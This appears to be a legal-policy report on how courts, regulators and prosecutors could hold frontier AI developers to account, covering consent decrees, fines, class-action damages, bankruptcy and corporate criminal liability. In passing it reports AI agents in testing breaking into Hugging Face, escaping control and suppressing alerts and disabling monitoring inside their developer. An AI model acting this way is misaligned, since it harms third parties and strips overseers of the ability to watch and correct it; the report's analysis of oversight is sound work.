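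Bonta does not seem to have publicly answered either letter, but the attack on Hugging Face led both states to act. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Delaware had served its own subpoena by early November, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

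Bonta then sued OpenAI on 16 November. The memorandum had left his other legal rights intact, and the title page of his complaint cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes rather than the memorandum. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

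The lawsuit also suggests that the agreement's regular meetings did not give the state enough information. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Bonta accusing OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the two sides settle, they could ask the judge to enter the terms as an order, and California would then have the contempt power that the 2025 agreement lacks.

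### Breaking up a company

The most famous American break-up, that of AT&T, came from a consent decree. The government sued the company again in 1974, and in 1982 AT&T agreed to replace its 1956 decree with a new one. On 1 January 1984 it gave up its 22 local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional groups. AT&T kept its long-distance business, factories and laboratories. A federal judge, Harold Greene, supervised the decree until Congress replaced it in 1996. By then AT&T's share of the long-distance market had fallen from about 90 percent to a little over half.

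In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for the Windows operating system and one for its other software. Microsoft appealed, and a year later an appeals court overturned the order because Jackson had held no proper hearing on the remedy and had talked privately to reporters about the case. The court upheld his finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, but the government stopped seeking a break-up and agreed to a consent decree instead.

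Google has also avoided having to sell its Chrome browser. Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, refused in September 2025 to order a sale. He instead banned exclusive distribution deals, including deals for Google's Gemini AI app, and made the company share some search data with competitors. He reasoned in part that AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. The government had at first asked that Google be made to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped that request in March 2025. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

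In a separate case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google held illegal monopolies in advertising technology, and the government asked her to order the sale of Google's advertising exchange. During closing arguments in November 2025, she worried that a sale would take too long, especially with an appeal likely. The same month, another judge rejected the FTC's bid to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta because the agency had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly.

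Forced sales are more common when companies merge, because the authorities can make them a condition of approval. In 2017 the FTC reviewed such sales from 2006 to 2012 and found that every sale of a complete, working business had preserved competition, but only about 70 percent of sales of selected assets had. So a court that separated an AI laboratory from its parent would probably have to transfer the staff, computing contracts and customers along with the model weights.

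Even a successful separation might not make AI safer. If Google had to sell Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, DeepMind would lose the advertising profits that help pay for training, which might slow it down. But it would also need to raise money quickly, and Google could build a new laboratory to compete with it. Antitrust law is meant to increase competition, and many people who worry about AI think competition already pushes developers to take risks.

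### What a decree for a frontier developer could contain

A consent decree could deal with the danger more directly. Suppose a developer settled a lawsuit like California's. The decree might include these terms:

- A monitor with a technical staff can inspect training runs, test results and internal records, and interview employees in private.
- The developer may not release a new model, or give it wide access to the company's own systems, until the monitor confirms that it has passed specified tests.
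- The developer tests hacking abilities only on computers with no route to the internet.
- The developer reports every escape or break-in to the state within 72 hours and keeps the evidence.
- Each breach carries a fixed penalty, and the judge can order a pause if breaches continue.

Several of these ideas have precedents. Microsoft's decree set up a committee of three software experts who could inspect its source code. After the Hugging Face attack, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other states asked OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the attack until the company could show that the tests were under control. They also asked OpenAI to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers. Their letter was only a request, but a decree could make the same terms binding.

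To deter a developer, the penalty has to be larger than the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model 30 days before the monitor approves it would earn the developer an extra $300 million. A penalty of $1 million a day would cost it $30 million, so it would still profit from releasing early. The penalty would have to exceed $10 million a day.

Vague terms could make the decree fail, as they did with Facebook's. The parties could argue for years about whether safeguards were "adequate", but a judge can tell whether a testing computer was connected to the internet. Precise terms go out of date, though, and compliance can be slow. Microsoft's decree ran until 2011 instead of 2007, largely because the company took so long to produce technical documents for its competitors. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so the monitor would need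 authority to update the tests, and a judge would need to be able to settle disputes within days.

The monitor could also miss important problems. Few experts both understand frontier training well and have no ties to a developer, and a monitor who relies on the company's own records may repeat PwC's mistake. The AI systems under inspection can also interfere with those records. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint mentions OpenAI's discovery that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Johnson adds that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. The monitor would therefore need separate logs that neither the developer's staff nor its models could change.

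A decree also binds only the company that signed it. If competitors kept releasing models without waiting for a monitor, the developer would lose customers and might ask the judge to relax the terms. The judge could refuse if the developer had foreseen that competition when it signed. The state could reduce this pressure by seeking similar decrees from several developers, but it would need a legal case against each.

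## Can fines and damages be large enough to matter?

EU law can fine a frontier developer billions of dollars, but the American statutes written for frontier AI allow only a few million per violation. Copyright and consumer-protection suits can cost a developer far more than those statutes, because courts multiply a modest sum by the number of works copied or consumers misled. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit.

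### The legal maximums

| Law | What it punishes | Maximum | Who enforces it | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Breaking the act's duties, giving wrong information, refusing an evaluation, or defying an order such as a withdrawal | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Banned uses of AI, such as social scoring | 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | Mainly national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
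| California's SB 53 | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, and breaches of the developer's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | California's attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Failures to report and false statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | New York's attorney general | 1 January 2027 |

The Commission can fine a model's developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The EU's highest court can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The 7 percent rate for banned practices, given in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, could also apply to a frontier developer, because those practices include deliberately manipulative techniques that cause significant harm.

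SB 53 mostly requires openness. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), a developer owes a penalty if it breaks its framework, misleads the public or fails to report an incident. But a developer that published a weak framework, followed it and reported everything would owe nothing under SB 53, even if its model caused a disaster.

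The attack on Hugging Face shows how narrow SB 53 is. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which sounds like a breach of SB 53, but the title page of the complaint does not cite that law. One reason may be that SB 53 provides only for money penalties, while the unfair-competition statute lets a judge order changes. The attack may also not have been a reportable incident under SB 53, which covers a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer only in some circumstances. Even if each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI has admitted were a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $80 million.

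The version of New York's RAISE Act passed in 2025 allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and people harmed by a violation cannot sue under the act (Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

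No frontier developer seems to have been publicly fined under the AI Act or SB 53 as of early December 2026. Both sets of powers are new, so this is weak evidence about how regulators will use them. In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million under an older law over ChatGPT's handling of personal data, and OpenAI challenged the decision in court.

### Eight minutes of revenue

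Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate it would take in $68 billion in a year, or about $129,000 a minute. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than eight minutes of revenue, and New York's $3 million is about 23 minutes. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion, or eleven days of revenue, which would be a substantial loss but would not threaten the company's survival.

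The EU's cap is also lower than it looks for a company growing this fast, because it is based on turnover in the financial year before the fine. In August 2025 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $5 billion a year. If it earned that much in 2025 as a whole, the Commission could fine it at most $150 million in December 2026, which is less than one day's revenue at the current rate. If the Commission waited until January, the cap would be based on 2026 turnover and would be many times higher.

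A company with other large businesses faces a much higher maximum fine. Alphabet took in about $400 billion in 2025, so a 3 percent fine on Google could reach $12 billion if the Commission counted the whole group's turnover.

### Could federal law override the state fines?

A state AI law stays in force unless Congress or a valid federal regulation overrides it, or a court strikes it down. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on enforcing state AI laws. That December, President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, so the administration needs to win lawsuits, persuade Congress or pressure states through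 federal funding.

The Justice Department has since moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law. As of early December 2026, no federal statute or court decision seems to have overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It is unclear whether federal pressure contributed to New York's tenfold cut in penalties. Hochul complained that the original bill imposed broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments mostly brought the law into line with California's.

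General consumer-protection laws are harder for the administration to target because they apply to every business and mostly predate ChatGPT by decades. Trump's order also exempted child safety from the national AI law that it told officials to draft, and child safety is central to the states' cases against OpenAI.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida's complaint contains ten counts, including negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General wants up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the state's consumer law, along with treble and punitive damages. A violation counts as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so wilfulness is easier to prove than it sounds.

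The case spent part of the summer in federal court. Florida had said it was making no federal claims, although it accuses OpenAI of ignoring federal rules on children's data as an example of unfair conduct. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September, according to Dickerson (2026), *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Florida then filed its motion to stop OpenAI from developing models without outside oversight. The motion also asks the judge to keep minors off ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

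On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The complaints share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, feeds users' delusions and coaches people to harm themselves or others. The complaints also cover the company's hacking agents. Idaho blames OpenAI for "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" (quoted in Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

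The eight states want fines of up to $50,000 per violation, the deletion of user data and limits on how OpenAI tests advanced models, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). They also want the order against self-improving models. Texas filed a consumer-protection suit against OpenAI and Altman nine days later (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Counting California's suit, filed in November, at least eleven states are suing the company, and none of the cases has reached trial.

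How much OpenAI could owe depends mainly on how a court counts violations. If a judge in Florida found that OpenAI had misled one million users and counted each user as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. If the judge counted 100 misleading advertisements instead, the maximum would be $1 million. The US Constitution also forbids excessive fines, which helped the Trump Organization escape its penalty of about $500 million in New York.

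Recent cases against Meta suggest that the larger count is possible. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and in August 2026 a judge added $567 million in other relief (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). New Mexico's law allows up to $5,000 per wilful violation, so the jury's figure implies at least 75,000 violations. Also in August 2026, Meta agreed to a settlement with nearly every state worth up to $18 billion. The maximum is about 9 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue, roughly the same share as its $5 billion privacy settlement in 2019.

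OpenAI will probably argue, as Meta did, that its product's output is protected speech and that the people harmed were already in crisis. The company also says in its defence that almost nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It can also cite the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August. But making the product safer does not excuse false statements about an earlier version, and Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

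*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) argues that state attorneys general are acting sooner against AI developers than they did against social media companies. Most of them sued Meta in 2023, 19 years after Facebook began, while Florida sued OpenAI less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. Even so, the Meta cases took almost three years to settle. With a similar delay, OpenAI would make any payment in 2029, after it had released many more models.

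Consumer-protection law also has a gap in its coverage of catastrophic risk. The states' main claim is that OpenAI sold a dangerous product while calling it safe. A developer that openly warned of the same dangers would be much harder to sue for deception, so developers could easily reduce this liability by promising less safety.

### How half a million books cost Anthropic $1.5 billion

American copyright law lets an owner claim statutory damages, which the court sets within legal limits, without proving any loss. They normally range from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, but can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The owner generally must have registered the work before the infringement began or soon after publication.

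Damages for one book are modest, and a lawsuit could easily cost more. But a class action lets a few plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had copied from pirate websites. In July 2025, a month after ruling that the pirated copies infringed copyright, Judge William Alsup certified a class covering those books, so that one trial could decide what Anthropic owed on all of them.

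Anthropic had downloaded about seven million pirated copies. The parties removed duplicates and books that did not meet the registration rules, which left about 482,000 works.

| Damages per work | Total for 482,000 works |
|---|---|
| $750, the normal minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the normal maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.3 billion |

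With the trial due in December 2025, Anthropic asked an appeals court to review the class certification, arguing that the potential damages put it under enormous pressure to settle. It settled in August for $1.5 billion, before the court ruled. The $13 billion it raised from investors the following month would not have covered even the normal maximum. The settlement was about four times the minimum and 2 percent of the highest possible award. If Anthropic saw a 5 percent chance of the highest award, its expected loss from that outcome alone was $3.6 billion, so paying $1.5 billion would have been reasonable even if it thought it would probably do much better at trial.

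Anthropic's class-action settlement with authors equalled about 30 percent of the company's annual revenue rate at the time, ten times the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent. Most of the authors would probably never have sued on their own. Music publishers also multiplied damages per work by the number of works in January 2026, when they sued Anthropic for more than $3 billion over about 20,000 songs.

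Statutory damages depend little on how dangerous a model is, though. Anthropic could have avoided most of this bill by buying the books, and its model would have been no safer. A developer whose model helped someone release a virus would instead face ordinary claims for compensation. Those claims have no fixed maximum, but each victim would have to prove that the model caused the loss and, usually, that the developer was careless.

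### Punitive damages

A court can award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish a defendant and deter others. Most states require proof of malice, fraud or reckless disregard for safety, and the proof must often be stronger than in an ordinary civil claim. Nebraska, one of the states suing OpenAI, does not allow punitive damages. Florida usually limits them to three times the compensation or $500,000, whichever is greater. The limit is higher if the defendant knowingly risked harm for unreasonable financial gain, and there is no limit if the defendant meant to cause harm.

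The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In 1996 the US Supreme Court overturned a $2 million punitive award to a man who had lost $4,000 when BMW sold him a repainted car as new. In 2003 it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. When compensation is substantial, punitive damages may be limited to the same amount as the compensation. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit.

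Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a new use for punitive damages in 2024. When a smaller accident shows that an AI developer took an uninsurable risk, courts would charge the developer for that risk. Weil calls a risk uninsurable if the disaster would cost more than any developer could pay or any insurer would cover. He wants courts to act before such a disaster because a developer has little financial reason to prevent the part of the loss that it could never pay, and after a large enough disaster there may be no working court to order payment.

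The size of the award follows from a simple balance:

D = q × C / p

Here p is the chance of the smaller accident, q is the chance of the catastrophe, C is the part of the catastrophe's cost that the developer could not pay, and D is the punitive award. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 10 percent chance of an accident causing $100 million in damage and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe with $10 trillion in unpaid losses. The catastrophe's expected unpaid cost is $1 billion. The developer would face the award in only one case out of ten, so D has to be $10 billion for the expected punitive damages to equal the $1 billion cost it would otherwise ignore.

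That award would be 100 times the compensation. Under the usual constitutional limit, a court could award perhaps $900 million, which covers only 9 percent of the risk. Weil can cite a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But the 2007 ruling weakens that argument, because almost none of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe would be parties to the lawsuit over the smaller accident.

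Weil would also let courts award these damages when the developer did not act with malice or recklessness, since a careful developer can still create an uninsurable risk. State legislatures could make that change, but they cannot remove the federal constitutional limit.

Even if the law allowed such awards, a court would have to estimate q, the chance of catastrophe, and experts disagree about it by factors of thousands. If the chance is one in a million, the right award in the example falls from $10 billion to $100 million. Judges would face the same difficulty when weighing an injunction against AI development. Weil's method at least applies only after a real accident, which gives the court some evidence about what went wrong and how close it came to something worse.

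The method fails if no smaller accident comes first. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous harm would give no one a reason to sue before then. Some small accidents are also unrelated to large risks. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice may injure people without being any more likely to cause a catastrophe, so charging its developer for the risk of one would be arbitrary.

Another problem is who gets the money. In the example, people who lost $100 million would collect another $10 billion for a disaster that never happened. A legislature could send most of the award to a public fund, as some states already do with part of punitive damages awards.

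Weil would add compulsory insurance, partly to give insurers a reason to inspect developers' safety work. But Anthropic has warned that a catastrophe might exceed the whole insurance industry's capacity. California also does not let insurers pay punitive damages, so a developer there would have to pay them from its own assets.

### What bankruptcy leaves to collect

A court can award more than a company owns, but nobody can collect the excess. Stockholders generally lose only the value of their shares. Once a company files for bankruptcy, private lawsuits for damages stop, and the plaintiffs have to claim a share of its assets alongside its other creditors. A state can continue a case for an injunction and ask the court to set the amount of a fine, but it cannot collect the fine outside the bankruptcy.

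Suppose a developer has assets worth $100 billion, owes $40 billion to lenders with a claim on its property, and owes $300 billion to the victims of a disaster. The lenders are paid first, which leaves $60 billion, or 20 cents for each dollar the victims are owed. Raising the victims' award to $3 trillion would cut that to 2 cents and take nothing more from the company. If the developer also owed a $10 billion fine and was liquidated, the government would get nothing, because fines and punitive damages rank behind compensation in a liquidation.

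Bankruptcy need not close a business. The Californian power company PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing an estimated $30 billion in claims over wildfires its equipment had started. It kept supplying electricity throughout and left bankruptcy in July 2020, after promising the victims $13.5 billion, half of it in its own shares. Many people who lost their homes therefore depended on the company's future profits for part of their compensation. An AI developer could use the same procedure, in which the existing managers normally stay in charge. Unless a court ordered otherwise, it could keep training models as long as it could pay for the computing power.

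## Can AI companies and their executives be prosecuted?

Prosecutors can charge an AI company and its managers with crimes. But they usually have to prove that some person at the company had a guilty mind, which is difficult when an AI agent did something that nobody intended. As of early December 2026, no prosecutor seems to have charged a frontier developer over what its models did. Florida is investigating OpenAI, and French judges are investigating Elon Musk's social network X, partly over its chatbot, Grok.

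### How a company commits a crime

Under US federal law, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This applies even if the employee is junior and even if the company had forbidden the conduct. The Supreme Court applied this rule, called respondeat superior, to criminal law in 1909, in a case against a railway that had paid illegal rebates. For serious crimes, some states also require that a senior manager was involved.

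The employee must also have the state of mind that the crime requires. The federal hacking statute, for instance, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. About 700 AI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to an investigation cited in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026). A person who did the same would have committed several crimes. But an AI agent is not an employee and has no state of mind that the law recognises, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. Slabe concludes that no existing offence squarely fits the attack.

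Existing law covers some related cases. An employee who deliberately uses an AI agent to hack a competitor is as guilty as one who uses any other tool. An employee who hides an attack from investigators may be guilty of obstructing justice, and the company may be guilty too.

A few crimes require only serious carelessness. In 2020 the California utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire caused by its badly maintained equipment. The judge fined it about $3.5 million, the most the law allowed, and nobody went to prison. A state could in principle bring the same charge against an AI developer, but it would have to prove that the developer's gross negligence caused deaths.

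A court can also put a convicted company on probation, with a judge supervising its reforms. PG&E was on probation when that fire started because a jury had convicted it over a 2010 gas explosion that killed eight people. Judge William Alsup supervised the company for five years and wrote at the end that it remained "a continuing menace to California".

### A crime of failing to prevent harm

English law traditionally held a company guilty only if the people who directed it were guilty, which made large companies hard to convict. In 2023 Parliament widened the rule for economic crimes to cover any senior manager acting within their authority. An AI agent is not a senior manager, so the wider rule doesn't cover acts that only an agent carried out.

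The same act created the offence of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors must prove that someone working for a large organisation committed fraud to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it shows that it probably had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. It can be guilty even if no manager knew about the fraud, but a person must have committed it.

Slabe proposes to adapt this offence to AI. Prosecutors would have to prove two things:

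1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute.
2. The company developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment.

The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence, so a trial would mostly be about its safeguards. Because internal use counts, the offence would cover accidents during testing, which most orders to withdraw a model would not cover.

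The law scholar Mihailis Diamantis has suggested the simpler change of treating a company's AI as if it were an employee. Slabe objects that the company's guilt would then not depend on how good its safeguards were. Prosecutors would still have to show a guilty mind. Diamantis would let courts infer one from a pattern of harmful conduct, but Slabe thinks the pattern could be difficult and expensive to prove.

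Some people would prefer strict liability, under which even a careful company is responsible for the harm it causes. Slabe accepts strict liability for compensation but not for serious crimes, because convicting companies that did everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction expresses and could discourage useful work.

Critics could also object that the offence is too harsh because the company must prove its innocence on the most important question. American courts might allow that, since in 1977 the Supreme Court let New York require a man accused of murder to prove a defence that would reduce his crime to manslaughter. But Slabe describes the new offence as negligence with the burden of proof reversed, and a judge might decide that carelessness is part of the crime and that the government must therefore prove it. Congress already punishes one failure of prevention, the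 failure to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, but only when the failure is wilful.

It is also unclear what "reasonable" would mean. Banks and auditors have decades of experience with fraud controls, while experts still disagree about how to contain an AI agent. Juries would have to choose between those experts' views after an accident, when any precaution the company skipped would look obvious.

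The offence could also discourage honesty. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed three break-ins it had missed. Under Slabe's proposal, such a disclosure could give prosecutors much of the evidence they need. Prosecutors could offer leniency to companies that report themselves, as they already do for bribery, but lawyers might still advise a developer not to review its tests too closely.

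The harm threshold would also exclude some near misses. Slabe asks how many near misses society will tolerate, but an accident that did little damage would not be a crime, even if it warned of a catastrophe as clearly as one that met the threshold. Slabe expects few convictions in any case, and wants the offence mainly to change how companies behave.

### Why prosecutors stopped charging large companies

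Even when prosecutors have a strong case, they often avoid seeking to convict a large company because of what happened to Arthur Andersen. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. As regulators began to investigate Enron, Andersen's staff shredded and deleted records.

Samuel Buell, one of the prosecutors, described the negotiations with Arthur Andersen in a book summarised in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*. The Justice Department offered the firm a deferred prosecution agreement, which would have spared it a guilty plea. Andersen refused and demanded that the department clear it of any wrongdoing. Prosecutors charged the firm and offered the agreement again, and Andersen gave the same answer.

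In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice. The conviction barred it from auditing public companies, and it gave up that business within months. About 28,000 people had worked for it in the United States. In 2005, when hardly anything was left of the firm, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the judge had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen's staff knew they were doing wrong.

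Defence lawyers used this to argue that criminal charges could destroy a company and thousands of innocent people's jobs, and prosecutors came to prefer settlements. In most years since the mid-2000s, the Justice Department has made roughly 20 to 40 deferred or non-prosecution agreements with companies. In a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors promise not to pursue a charge at all if the company meets their conditions.

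Buell thinks people drew the wrong lesson from the Andersen case. The firm was unusually fragile because its business depended on its reputation for honesty, and clients had begun to leave before it was charged. It was also already under a consent decree after two earlier scandals. Buell argues that prosecutors have to be willing to charge a company that refuses a reasonable settlement, because otherwise no company would take the threat seriously.

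### Do convicted companies fail?

Nobody had checked what usually happens to convicted companies until Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, used a database of convicted organisations to find out. He identified 51 publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the results from a draft of the paper:

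| What happened to the company | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still in business, on the same stock exchange and under the same name | 36 | 71% |
| Merged with or sold to another company on good terms | 11 | 22% |
| Failed | 4 | 8% |
| Failed because of the conviction | 0 | 0% |

Markoff concludes that prosecutors should convict more companies and reserve deferred prosecution agreements for the rare cases in which a conviction threatens a company's core business. Many of the convictions came with plea agreements that required compliance programmes, so prosecutors did not need to defer prosecution to get reforms.

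The study has a serious selection problem, because prosecutors chose which companies to convict. If they offered deferrals to the companies most likely to collapse, the companies they convicted would have been more likely to survive anyway. Prosecutors also shape guilty pleas to limit the damage. In 2009 the drug company Pfizer settled a marketing case by having a subsidiary plead guilty, which let the rest of the company keep selling to public health programmes. Most of the companies in the study, unlike Andersen, also did not depend on a licence that they would lose if convicted.

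The sample is also small, at 51 companies. If each conviction had a 6 percent chance of destroying the company, there would still be about a 4 percent chance of seeing no such failure among them. Markoff's data therefore make a high risk very unlikely but cannot rule out a risk of a few percent, which might still worry a prosecutor when the company has tens of thousands of employees.

Later convictions show that even companies that depend on licences can survive if regulators cooperate. In 2015 Citicorp, JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and the Royal Bank of Scotland pleaded guilty to conspiring to manipulate currency prices. Regulators helped them keep operating by waiving rules that would have restricted parts of their business. TD Bank also survived after pleading guilty in 2024 over its weak controls against money laundering. A regulator did cap the size of its American retail bank, which probably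 worried investors more than the conviction did.

An AI developer would probably survive a conviction too. It does not need a licence to sell its models in the United States, and it could lose public contracts without losing most of its income. Hospitals and banks might hesitate to trust a convicted supplier, but they would have to weigh their doubts against the cost of switching. If Congress required federal charters for developers, as some have proposed, a conviction that led to the loss of a developer's charter could be as destructive as Andersen's was.

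### What happened when Boeing broke its agreement

Boeing's case shows that a company may face few consequences for breaking a deferred prosecution agreement. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the aviation regulator about a flight-control system. The same day, the department filed a deferred prosecution agreement in which Boeing admitted responsibility.

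In January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. That May the Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a proper compliance programme. This meant Boeing could be prosecuted on the original charge, and in July it agreed to plead guilty. According to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal on 5 December 2024. He objected to a diversity requirement for choosing the company's monitor and to the court's limited role in supervising it.

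In May 2025, after President Trump had taken office and weeks before the trial was due to begin, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and signed a non-prosecution agreement. Boeing promised about $1.1 billion, which Insurance Journal (2026) breaks down into $444.5 million for the victims' families, a $243.6 million fine and $455 million for its own compliance, safety and quality programmes. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor.

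The department argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, which would then escape further punishment (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). That was a real risk, although Boeing had admitted responsibility in 2021 and agreed to plead guilty in 2024. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 of the victims' families supported the deal.

O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but found that he had no authority to reject it. The families who opposed the deal appealed and lost in the Fifth Circuit on 31 March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*). The court held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot, because Boeing's breach had ended the government's obligations under it. It also held that the victims' rights law gave it no power to review whether dropping the charge was in the public interest.

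In 2023 the same court had called the families' challenge premature. Their lawyer complained that the court then treated their second challenge as too late (*A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

Boeing did pay for the breach, and prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the new agreement. But it avoided a conviction, and its new fine was less than half a percent of its annual revenue. Prosecutors alone decided whether Boeing had broken the first agreement and what to do about it, and a new administration was free to decide differently. By contrast, a judge can punish a breach of a consent decree as contempt. Given the choice, an AI developer would have good reason to prefer an agreement with prosecutors to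 a consent decree.

### How often do executives go to prison?

To convict an executive of a company's crime, prosecutors normally have to prove that the executive took part in it or knowingly helped, which is hard in a large company where many people share each decision. The only person prosecutors charged over Boeing's 737 MAX was a test pilot, Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

The law scholar Brandon Garrett, who compiled the database that Markoff used, examined 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements with companies from 2001 to 2014. Prosecutors charged individuals in only 104 of those cases, or 34 percent. They charged 414 people in total, most of them middle managers, and fewer than half of the 414 went to prison.

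Chief executives sometimes go to prison, most often for lying to investors and more rarely for running a dangerous business. Don Blankenship, who ran Massey Energy at the time of its fatal 2010 mine explosion, served a year for conspiring to violate mine safety rules. The jury acquitted him of more serious charges that he had misled regulators and investors about safety.

A few laws make executives easier to convict. Under the responsible-corporate-officer doctrine, an executive can be guilty of a violation they neither took part in nor knew about, if they had the authority to prevent it. They can escape conviction by showing they were powerless to prevent it. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in 1943 and confirmed it in 1975, when it upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with rats in a food warehouse.

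Park was fined only $250. Courts have since allowed short prison terms, including three months each for two egg producers whose eggs gave thousands of people salmonella. The doctrine mainly applies to food, medicines and some environmental offences, where the public cannot protect itself. The public arguably cannot protect itself from advanced AI either, but no American AI law imposes this kind of liability. California's and New York's frontier-AI statutes provide only for civil penalties.

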